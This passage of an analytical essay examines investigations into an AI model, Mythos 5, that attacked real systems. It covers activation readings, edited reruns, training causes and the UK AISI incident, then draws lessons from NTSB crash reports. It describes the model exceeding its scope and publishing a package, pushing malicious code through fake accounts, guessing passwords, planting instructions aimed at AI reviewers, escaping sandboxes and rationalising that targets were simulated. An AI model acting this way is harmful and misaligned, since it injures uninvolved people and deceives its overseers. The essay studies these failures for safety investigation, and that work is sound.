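For the "this is real" signal, researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text used the word "real" or questioned the simulation, because the NLA might have been repeating that text. They do not report how often the signal appears when the environment is simulated, which would help show how often the NLA produces it by mistake. If the NLA made this mistake in 10% of actions, that would account for 23 of the 44. The word "real" is also ambiguous. In one case the model described a payment page as simulated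 while the NLA described a real payment page, but "real" might mean only that the page had loaded properly.

For the rationalisation signal, researchers ran the NLA five times on each answer and counted the signal as present only if at least three runs showed signs of rationalisation on at least ten tokens. Anthropic offers a benign reading of the results. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued with the task afterwards, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text.

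The internal research model provides the closest thing to a control. Researchers asked whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, it said no but continued its task, and 10 of those answers had a stable rationalisation signal. Researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

That comparison doesn't rule out the benign reading, because answers in which the model stops contain no argument for continuing. There may also have been few such answers. If they were only the 15 other answers in which the model said no to the same question, a signal that occurs in 5% of such answers would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

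Anthropic considers the readings inconclusive by themselves but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems about right, because Anthropic gives more weight to cases in which both tools point to similar concepts, and here they agree only loosely. One tool detected uncertainty, while the other detected a claim that the environment was real.

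### Different deciding factors in two other incidents

The internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, decided that the internet was a replica, and broke into an outside system. It later recognised a real company's name and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. In edited reruns, the two models responded differently to new information.

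| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | Company made to look fictitious | Stopped in 0% |
| Internal research model | Neutral opening to its reasoning | Stopped in 14% |
| Internal research model | Opening that states the situation is real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the company in 69% |
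| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | Acted in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the system that access is not permitted | Acted in 23%, mostly by reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator prohibiting access | Acted in 0% |

Opus 4.7's behavior depended on permission. More proof that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model already accepted that. Whether the target was real did matter for the internal research model, but that model stopped reliably only when researchers put the conclusion that the target was real directly into its reasoning.

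The first row also weakens Anthropic's suggestion in July that this model's decision to stop was a sign that newer models might respond better. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If the outcomes of the blocks are closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

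The lack of a way to quit may have been another cause. In a further experiment, researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When they restarted it from the point where its target had gone down, it abandoned the task within four turns in every rerun.

The explanation that Claude mistook the real internet for a simulation would therefore be wrong for Opus 4.7 and incomplete for the other two models. All three incidents depended on the misconfigured connection, but a change that would have stopped one model might not have stopped another.

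### How much of the run the evidence covers

The best-supported causal claims about Mythos 5 rest on edited reruns. An unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped the original plan, but weaker signs did not. A reminder about scope worked best when it was recent. The edits changed the text the model read, not its activations, so they identify information its behaviour depended on but not the computation that turned this information into an action. They also don't explain why training gave Mythos 5 this disposition.

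The claims about unwritten doubt and rationalisation rest on readings of activations, and Anthropic reports no intervention on what the tools found. Researchers could change "real" to "simulated" in an NLA description and add the resulting difference to the model's activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with the reward. They could also ablate the relevant representations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that removing a model's representations of being in a test can bring out harmful tendencies that it had concealed. Without such an experiment, we can't tell whether the doubt, even if it was real, affected what Mythos 5 did.

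Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about the reruns and activation readings. But there is a good case for giving the reruns the most weight in a finding about cause, because they don't depend on the model knowing why it acted or reporting it honestly. The July diagnosis went wrong by relying on the model's own account. In the longer reruns, however, another Claude model had to invent the tool outputs, so the model being tested may have behaved differently than it would have in the original environment.

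The reruns also cover little of the incident. The experiment on signs of realism followed the model for five turns from each of two points in a run of 1,881 actions. Both points came more than 1,300 actions before the model published the package, so a model that abandoned the plan at action 67 could have returned to it later. The count of what the model wrote about the evidence seems to cover only part of the run too. Anthropic found three cases in which the model clearly treated evidence as real and reports this as 1% of all actions, but three is 1.1% of about 270 actions, and the full run had 1,881.

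The NLA's "this is real" signal comes from 234 actions, or 12% of the run. Each NLA description covers one activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens to consider whether its internet was real. The assessment contains no circuit or attribution graph for any action by Mythos 5, so the components that produced the decision to upload the package are still unknown.

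## The search for a single training cause of Mythos 5's behaviour

Mythos 5 was more likely than most other Claude models to go ahead with the package upload, presumably because of its training. In its September assessment, Anthropic looked for the part of training that had produced the biased reasoning but did not find a single root cause. It still doesn't fully understand why the problem was so severe in this model.

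The search concentrated on reinforcement learning (RL). In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, an automatic scorer rates each attempt, and the developer adjusts the network to make highly rated behaviour more likely. A task together with its scoring rules is called an environment, and one attempt is called an episode. If environments reward a bad habit, the habit should become more common as training goes on.

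### Excuses during training

Anthropic used language models to search training episodes for mild biased reasoning, in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then acted against it. The language models flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training, 1.7% midway through and 2.0% late. The rates for four other Claude models fell or stayed roughly level. Anthropic infers that its training environments don't directly encourage such reasoning.

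A falling rate of excuses doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become less likely to make them when it is stuck, because the model also gets better at its tasks and is stuck less often. Suppose that early in training a model is stuck on 10% of its tasks, meaning that it can't complete them honestly, and makes excuses in 34% of those. The overall rate is 3.4%. If by the end it is stuck on only 4% of tasks but makes excuses in half of those, the overall rate is 2.0%, even though the rate when it is stuck has risen. The package incident happened when Mythos 5 was stuck, in an exercise that apparently had no solution within its scope.

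The excuse Mythos 5 relied on during the incident, that nothing was real, also appeared in only 0.5% of the flagged episodes. In 42.1% of them the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it was doing, and in 18.6% it made up a reason to give up.

A separate search looked for episodes in which a model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and used being in a sandbox as an excuse. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes matched, or one in 4,000. They were concentrated in tasks that required the model to operate a mock website or application. Some of these tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, Mythos 5 had no payment card of its own and decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. In others, it guessed large numbers of passwords or reset the passwords on other accounts.

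This resembles the incident much more closely, and it suggests how the habit could have arisen. The model was right that these websites were fake. As Anthropic points out, a model that does much of its training in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. One in 4,000 is rare, but the episodes' influence also depends on the scores they earned.

But comparisons between models don't fit a simple version of this explanation. Within these families of tasks, the behaviour fell from 0.65% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5's late figure was higher, at 0.21%, yet it did something severely harmful in only 31% of runs of the simulated incident, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Anthropic gives no early figure for Opus 5, so a higher early rate might still explain why Mythos 5 did severe harm more often.

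### The environments Anthropic left out

Developers can also use RL to teach a model to stop when it can't complete a task legitimately. They can take an ordinary task, make it impossible for a legitimate reason, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic calls these tasks alignment environments. It had early versions of a few when it trained Mythos 5, but was unsure of their quality, and weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazier.

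Anthropic therefore trained two versions of the model, one with these environments and one without them. The second version's rewards also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. In its pre-release report, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind that of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the environments out was a mistake and likely contributed to the model being unusually misaligned.

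The main evidence is an experiment comparing two branches of the model that started from the same checkpoint, a copy of the network saved midway through RL. One branch became the released Mythos 5, and the other was trained on a broader set of alignment environments. Anthropic ran the checkpoint and both branches through 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, and had another model score the results from 1 (best) to 10.

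| Version | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through RL | 5.2 | 6 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |

The mean score fell by 2.4 points with the extra environments and by 1.1 without them. This is fairly good evidence that the environments reduce biased reasoning, but much weaker evidence that their absence caused it. The checkpoint scored 5.2 before the branches split, so something else had already produced the bias. The missing environments can explain only why the bias didn't fall further.

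Leaving the environments out might still pass the but-for test, if including them would have prevented the upload. But so would the lack of any other safeguard that would have prevented it, such as a correctly configured network. It is also unclear whether including the environments would have prevented the upload, because the experiment measured average scores in simulations, and a branch that averages 2.8 can still reason badly in a particular case.

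Mythos Preview had a mean score of about 2.4 in a similar test, presumably without being trained in any such environments, since only early versions of them existed when Anthropic trained Mythos 5. If so, the absence of these environments isn't enough to explain a high score, because a model can reason with little bias without them.

The environments also may not account for the whole difference between the branches. The released version was trained with the new penalty for unnecessary questions, which might have taught it to settle doubts about scope by itself instead of asking. If the other branch kept the old rewards, some of the 1.3-point gap could come from the penalty. A cleaner test would be to train several pairs of branches that differed only in the alignment environments, then restart each from action 67 of the incident.

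### Reward hacking and sandbox escapes

Another possible cause is reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing what the task's designers intended. Anthropic suspects this is the main reason some of its models try to leave their sandboxes more often than others, though it has not confirmed a root cause. It tested the models on simulated software, data and infrastructure tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary.

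Its best evidence comes from a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking. They put the variant in a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models, including Mythos 5, never did. As in emergent misalignment, training a model on one kind of misbehaviour led to broader misbehaviour.

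Because the researchers changed the training themselves, this is good evidence that reward hacking *can* lead to such attacks, but it doesn't establish that reward hacking led to Mythos 5's. Mythos 5's rate of zero might mean that reward hacking had affected it less than the variant. The rate might also be zero because the scenario stated that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability would not count as a solution.

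The models also rank differently on different failures, which is hard to reconcile with a single cause.

| Model | Mean biased-reasoning score | Severely harmful act in the simulated incident | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.7 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | About 4 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 0% |

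Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 reasoned with slightly more bias than Mythos 5, yet did severe harm less than half as often. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs, more often than Mythos 5, but did severe harm in only 27%. An automated tester improvised each scenario, so the exact rates are unreliable. Still, biased reasoning probably doesn't fully explain why Mythos 5's score for harm is so high. Capability may also contribute, since a model can't upload a package if it can't get past a registration check, however biased its reasoning is.

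### A second incident, at the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had run a capture-the-flag challenge 122 times across several models, and an agent had taken such action in 10 runs. Mythos 5 was responsible in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

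XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After failing to solve the challenge by permitted means, Mythos 5 concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where developers share code. It submitted malicious code to a project whose real developer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. When a reviewer pointed out problems, it called them an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the change, and the run ended only when the model reached its token limit.

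AISI had switched internet access on deliberately, so a misconfigured connection can't be the cause. The test design may have contributed in other ways. In some challenges, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the network that the intended solution required, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 such runs. The news site The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. AISI treats alignment failures as one contribution to the incident (AISI, 2026) and has also tightened its test security.

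AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. In AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a compaction summary to restart the worst run from the point where the model was about to submit its code. The original summary had called the developer a "persona", so they made the wording neutral. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tool outputs. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the attack.

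With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 it still continued the attack in every run. Only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" did it usually stop, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 runs. (These counts include preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.)

In the package incident, a plain statement that the system was real had been enough to stop the original plan. Some of the contrast could come from where the text appeared or how far each attack had gone, but the contrast still suggests that no single belief determined what Mythos 5 did in both cases.

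The researchers also asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real, and catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested. The most common, with a frequency of 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its owner must be an AI agent planted by the organisers. This is invalid because many human programmers keep such a file. Mythos 5's answers also leaned more towards simulation as the task went on, although nothing it saw supported this.

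Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", which closely matches what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They argue that it doesn't reflect a lack of ability, because less capable Claude models made fewer invalid arguments. But the number of invalid arguments partly measures how often a model got the answer wrong, because the developer was real and any argument that the developer was simulated had to be flawed somewhere.

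They then placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rates were 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

The models also gave different reasons for stopping. Newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to register an email account. This suggests that capability is part of the explanation. Opus 4.8 may have been about as willing to attack as Mythos 5 but less able to, and it often ran out of context before the scenario ended.

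Järviniemi and colleagues offer two hypotheses about training:

- RL may favour models that reach whatever conclusion helps them complete the task, because a model earns its reward for finishing and not for judging the evidence fairly.
- Alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks, which would explain why Mythos 5's answers and actions differed.

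They call their evidence for these causes relatively indirect because they lack information about the training. Anthropic has that information, and its flat or falling rates count somewhat against the first hypothesis but don't refute it, as the example of the model that makes more excuses when stuck shows. The second hypothesis could be true regardless of those rates.

In its October investigation, Anthropic examined the worst transcript in depth and then the eight others. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the password of the evaluation computer in six of those eight, and tried to plant instructions to steer AI code reviewers in five. Anthropic judged the incident comparable in seriousness to the package upload. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the behaviour as severe overreach and dishonesty. Anthropic had found no attempt at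 concealment in the four incidents it assessed in September, so an explanation of Mythos 5's disposition now has to account for why it deceived people as well as why it misread evidence.

### Better training or better recognition of tests

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared, and that newer Claude models behaved much better. XenoSpectrum reports that they disagree about why the newer models improved. If changes in training caused the improvement, those changes could offer clues to what went wrong with Mythos 5, but if the newer models behaved better because they recognised that they were being tested, the improvement would reveal little about the cause.

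According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested in its October assessment that improved alignment training may have contributed. In September, Anthropic had hypothesised that updated training environments had caused the decline in biased reasoning, but it was cautious about how far its simulated tests applied to the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models are also much more likely to recognise an alignment test. These positions differ mostly in emphasis, since training may have helped even if AISI can't tell how much.

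Recognising a test can make a model look worse or better than it is. The model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are fake and expects no harm, or it may refrain from attacking because it thinks researchers are checking its alignment. AISI's doubt about the newer models concerns the second effect. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but it identified the test's purpose in 45% of answers when researchers asked afterwards.

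The 2% may be too low, since Anthropic's pre-release report found that Mythos 5 did not always write down that it was aware of being tested. Part of the difference between models could therefore come from how openly they mention a test rather than how often they notice one.

Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in its models' activations. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

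A rough calculation suggests that test awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If awareness had stopped every attack in 35% of Mythos 5.1's runs in AISI's scenarios, and the model had attacked as often as Mythos 5 in the other 65%, it would have attacked in 39% of runs overall, far more than the observed 0.3%. The calculation could easily be wrong, because AISI's scenarios may be much easier to recognise as tests than Anthropic's audits, and readings of activations can miss awareness. Still, awareness alone could explain the 0.3% rate only if it stopped an attack in nearly every run that would otherwise have included one.

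Reruns of the real incidents also suggest that training is part of the explanation. In Anthropic's single-turn reruns of the three incidents it studied in depth, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% to 85% of the time. The transcripts came from real systems, so they had fewer of the artificial details that might reveal an alignment test.

In AISI's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but both frequently continued the attack when they took over Mythos 5's run, even in conditions where they said it would harm a real person. XenoSpectrum's summary of the October investigations similarly reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that attacks already under way almost never stopped. Newer training may have made the models much less likely to start an attack while doing less to stop them continuing one.

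### METR's independent investigation

Most of the evidence about training comes from Anthropic, which also trained the model. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, to examine all four of Anthropic's own incidents. The agreement had an initial term of eight weeks and could be extended. METR has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, AISI was also sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

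This access could help METR check how Anthropic classified its training episodes and why it left the alignment environments out. To test whether that decision caused the behaviour, someone would have to train new versions of Mythos 5 that differed in one respect at a time and see which still attacked.

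## How accident boards name a cause when evidence is missing

Retraining a large model several times to settle one causal question would be expensive, so an investigator may have to report without doing so. Accident boards often issue reports with part of the explanation missing. The NTSB never established what ignited the fuel when TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the NTSB did not explain why the car's software kept misidentifying her.

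### Ruling out a bomb or missile

TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, broke up over the Atlantic about 12 minutes after leaving New York. All 230 people on board died, and both flight recorders stopped without warning. The NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean* (2000) considers three explanations: a structural failure, a bomb or missile, and an explosion of fuel vapour in the centre wing tank, located in the aircraft's body between the wings.

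The wreckage was evidence against a structural failure. Investigators found small fatigue cracks, but none had joined into a crack that could have broken the aircraft apart. All eight latches on the forward cargo door were still attached to their pins, which counted against some people's suspicion that the door had opened in flight.

A bomb or missile was harder to dismiss because the FBI had found traces of explosives on three pieces of wreckage, and 258 of 736 witnesses had reported a streak of light. But a bomb or warhead pits and craters the metal around it and bends the edges of holes back like petals. Investigators found no such damage on any recovered part of the structure, including the three pieces with traces of explosives. They had recovered about 95% of the fuselage, and the gaps that remained were scattered and too small for any one of them to have contained all the damage from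 a blast.

The NTSB never identified the source of the traces of explosives. The aircraft had carried troops in 1991, and a police officer had hidden explosives on board to train a dog about a month before the accident. But tests showed that such traces disappear after two days in seawater, and most of the wreckage had been underwater for longer. The NTSB therefore thought it quite possible that military ships, vehicles or clothing had contaminated the pieces during recovery.

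The streak that witnesses reported was probably the burning aircraft, which kept climbing after its nose broke off. This explanation fits the timing in most of the witness reports. In the NTSB's reconstruction, the large fireball developed about 34 seconds after the tank exploded, so anyone who saw a missile launch would have seen the fireball at least 41 seconds later. A helicopter pilot who saw both the streak and the fireball estimated that they were one to five seconds apart.

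The accounts of 56 witnesses still didn't fit the NTSB's explanation easily, and the board attributed them to perspective, leading questions and unreliable memory. This is the weakest part of its argument, since an investigator could dismiss almost any awkward testimony in the same way. But the case against a missile doesn't depend on it, because the physical evidence didn't come from the witnesses.

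### What the tank tests established

The NTSB also needed positive evidence for a tank explosion. The first pieces to fall from the aircraft came from around the centre wing tank. A beam inside the tank had swung forward and left marks on the structure in front of it, which suggested that pressure had built up behind the beam.

Investigators then tested whether fuel vapour could have produced that pressure. They recreated the flight in another 747 and measured temperatures of 101°F to 127°F in the tank. In laboratory tests at the same simulated altitude, the vapour was flammable at temperatures as low as 96.4°F. Burning it raised the pressure by 39 to 52 pounds per square inch, more than the 20 to 25 at which the beam would fail. They also blew up the tank of a retired 747 in England, but with propane and near sea level. A tank explosion had also destroyed a Boeing 737 in the Philippines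 in 1990.

It was much harder to determine what had ignited the vapour. The minimum spark energy needed to ignite this fuel is generally put at 0.25 millijoules, but the laboratory tests suggested that at least 0.5 millijoules would have been necessary on this flight. Investigators used this threshold to reject several sources by measurement. They rejected others on different evidence, such as one expert's calculation that a meteorite should hit an aircraft somewhere in the world about once every 59,000 to 77,000 years.

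| Claim | Main evidence | NTSB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb or missile strike started the breakup | No blast damage | Ruled out |
| Passengers' electronic devices ignited the vapour | A tenth of the power needed for a spark in tests | "Played no role" |
| Static electricity ignited it | At most about 0.03 millijoules | "Very unlikely" |
| Interference from the aircraft's own wiring ignited it | At most 0.125 millijoules | "Unlikely" |
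| A short circuit sent excess voltage into the fuel-gauge wiring | Damaged wiring common in older aircraft | "Most likely" |
| How and where the energy was released in the tank | Insufficient evidence | Not determined |

The fuel gauge's wiring was the only wiring inside the tank, and its normal voltage was too low to ignite the vapour. For the wiring to cause ignition, a short circuit outside the tank would have had to put a higher voltage on it, and something inside the tank would then have had to release the energy.

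Most of the evidence for the first step showed only that it could have happened. Boeing's specifications allowed this wiring to run beside circuits carrying up to 350 volts, and investigators found damaged wires in every older aircraft they examined. There was little direct evidence. About two minutes before the explosion, the captain remarked on a "crazy" fuel-flow reading. In the last second of the recording, the usual electrical background noise on the captain's channel dropped out twice, and the NTSB found no other such dropouts on the tape. The NTSB thought that deposits on the gauge's components might have helped release the energy in the second step, but could not confirm it.

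In its probable-cause statement, the NTSB names the tank explosion without qualification. In a separate sentence, it says that the source of ignition "could not be determined with certainty", and that a short circuit was the most likely "of the sources evaluated". According to Lopez, a journalist who covered the findings, the NTSB's Bernard Loeb called the tank explosion an "inescapable conclusion" but said of the short circuit, "We cannot be certain that this occurred".

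A source can be the "most likely of the sources evaluated" and still probably not be the cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators give a short circuit a 40% chance of being the cause, the other sources they evaluated 10% combined, and sources nobody had thought of 50%. The short circuit would be the most likely source evaluated, but it probably wasn't the cause.

### Remedies that didn't depend on the spark

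The uncertainty mattered less because some remedies, such as making the vapour less flammable, would work whatever the source of ignition. In 1998, before the NTSB had finished, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also ordered airlines to shield the fuel-gauge wiring on older 747s and separate it from other circuits, which would help if a short circuit had caused the explosion.

The NTSB concluded that relying only on eliminating ignition sources was "fundamentally flawed", because experience had shown that nobody could predict them all. It named this design philosophy as a contributing factor, along with the placement of heat sources under the tank. An industry and government working group had estimated that centre tanks heated from below were flammable for about 30% of operating time, compared with 7% for wing tanks. The group recommended limiting new designs to 7%.

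An investigator who can't tell which of several internal mechanisms made a model misbehave could look for a similar remedy, such as requiring a person to approve every upload to a public repository. Such a remedy may cost more than fixing the likely mechanism, as it did for aircraft. The working group estimated that filling tanks with inert gas or foam would cost $20 billion or more over ten years.

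### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software registered in the seconds before the crash.

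| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
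| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The NTSB examined the rules that turned these classifications into driving decisions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving across the road. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then waited a second before braking because Uber had added a delay to avoid sudden manoeuvres after false alarms. By then the car couldn't avoid the crash within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

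The NTSB did not explain why the classifier kept switching between labels. At one point it attributes the failure to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. That explains why the software didn't predict that she would cross, but not why it classified her as a vehicle, since the NTSB also notes that the software could identify pedestrians in such places. The NTSB's evidence about the software came largely from Uber, which supplied the data summary and a playback of the sensor readings. Of the three members the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists for the group that studied the automation, one worked for Uber and one for Volvo.

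The probable cause was that the operator, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the automated system. She had been streaming a television show and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Braking tests at the site showed that the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend.

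The NTSB could reach this finding without understanding the classifier because the log recorded the classifier's outputs. Investigators could take those outputs as fixed and ask what would have happened with an attentive driver, and the answer would be the same whatever computation had produced them.

### Why the operator and not the software?

The software also passes the but-for test. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking for whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

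Uber also simulated the crash with a later version of its software, which identified the woman as a pedestrian and began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Unlike the old version, it kept an object's history when the label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and didn't delay braking. Because the simulation tested these changes together, it shows that better software would have prevented the crash, but not which changes were necessary.

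So the choice of probable cause rested on a judgement about responsibility as well as on the evidence. That judgement is reasonable in that everyone expected experimental software to make mistakes, and the operator was there to catch them. But the NTSB also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed video of them. If almost anyone would eventually stop paying attention in that job, the operator's inattention explains less than the arrangement that relied on the operator's attention.

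The NTSB listed that arrangement as a contributing factor. It cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The software's misclassifications appear in the findings but not in the probable-cause statement.

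### One probable cause or a list of factors

US rules allow the NTSB to name more than one probable cause, but in both cases it named one and listed everything else as contributing factors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains the international standard for aircraft accident investigations, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, investigators can list causes, contributing factors or both, and should include deeper, systemic ones. It defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

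That definition of a contributing factor is easier to meet than the but-for test, and it suits reruns in which an edit makes a harmful action less common without eliminating it. But like the contributing-cause test that the Supreme Court rejected in *Burrage*, it sets no minimum for how much a factor must contribute.

Some safety researchers object to singling out a cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents in complex systems result from inadequate control over how the parts interact. In her view, tracing a chain of events back to a root cause encourages investigators to stop at a convenient event, often an action by the person nearest the accident. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, goes further, arguing that investigators construct causes rather than find them, because what they call the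 cause is the point where they decided to stop looking. Both criticisms could be made of the Tempe finding.

The usual reply is that naming a cause helps people decide what to fix. A regulator can't tell where to start from a list of twenty equally weighted factors. Flight 800 supports this reply because naming the ignition of flammable vapour in the tank identified two things engineers could change, the vapour and the wiring.

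The Tempe investigation supports this much less. The NTSB made six recommendations about safety plans, permits and risk management. It addressed them to federal and state authorities, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber, but none to operators. The recommendations were based on the contributing factors, while the named cause mainly described the last safeguard to fail. A probable cause is most useful when it names something that the report's recipients can change.

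### What carries over to a learned model

The Tempe method can be applied fairly easily to AI failures. An investigator can take an AI agent's recorded actions as given and test whether a permission check or an attentive supervisor would have prevented the harm. Anthropic's first diagnosis of the Mythos 5 upload, a misconfigured connection, was largely of this kind. Such a finding can be sound even if nobody understands the model, but a developer can't use it to work out how to change the model itself.

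A report on an AI failure can also give each finding its own level of certainty, as the Flight 800 report does. An investigator could state firmly that a model ignored a restriction, call one internal mechanism the most likely reason, and say that the mechanism's origin in training is unknown. But the NTSB could make firm statements because it had ruled out other explanations, which is much harder to do inside a neural network.

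Investigators could exclude a bomb because they knew what marks it would have left and how much space those marks would take up. They could exclude static electricity because a spark needs a minimum energy to ignite the vapour. The NTSB acknowledged that its list of ignition sources was incomplete, but known physics also limited the unlisted sources, since any of them would have had to supply that minimum energy.

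Researchers have no such catalogue for the unexplained part of a network. They don't know what marks a hidden motive or a misread instruction must leave in a model's activations, so finding none is weak evidence that neither played a part. A small gap is also less reassuring in a network, because the 5% of variance that a sparse autoencoder misses can still determine which token the model writes, whereas the missing 5% of the fuselage could not have contained the damage from a bomb.

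An AI investigator is better off in another respect. Some of the evidence from Flight 800 was lost for good. Divers never recovered the motor of one fuel pump, for example, so the NTSB had to rely on tests of similar pumps and couldn't entirely rule that one out. A developer that keeps a model's parameters and the full record of an incident still has the whole computation and can rerun it with one part altered. Investigators' main limitation is their ability to interpret the evidence, which may improve.

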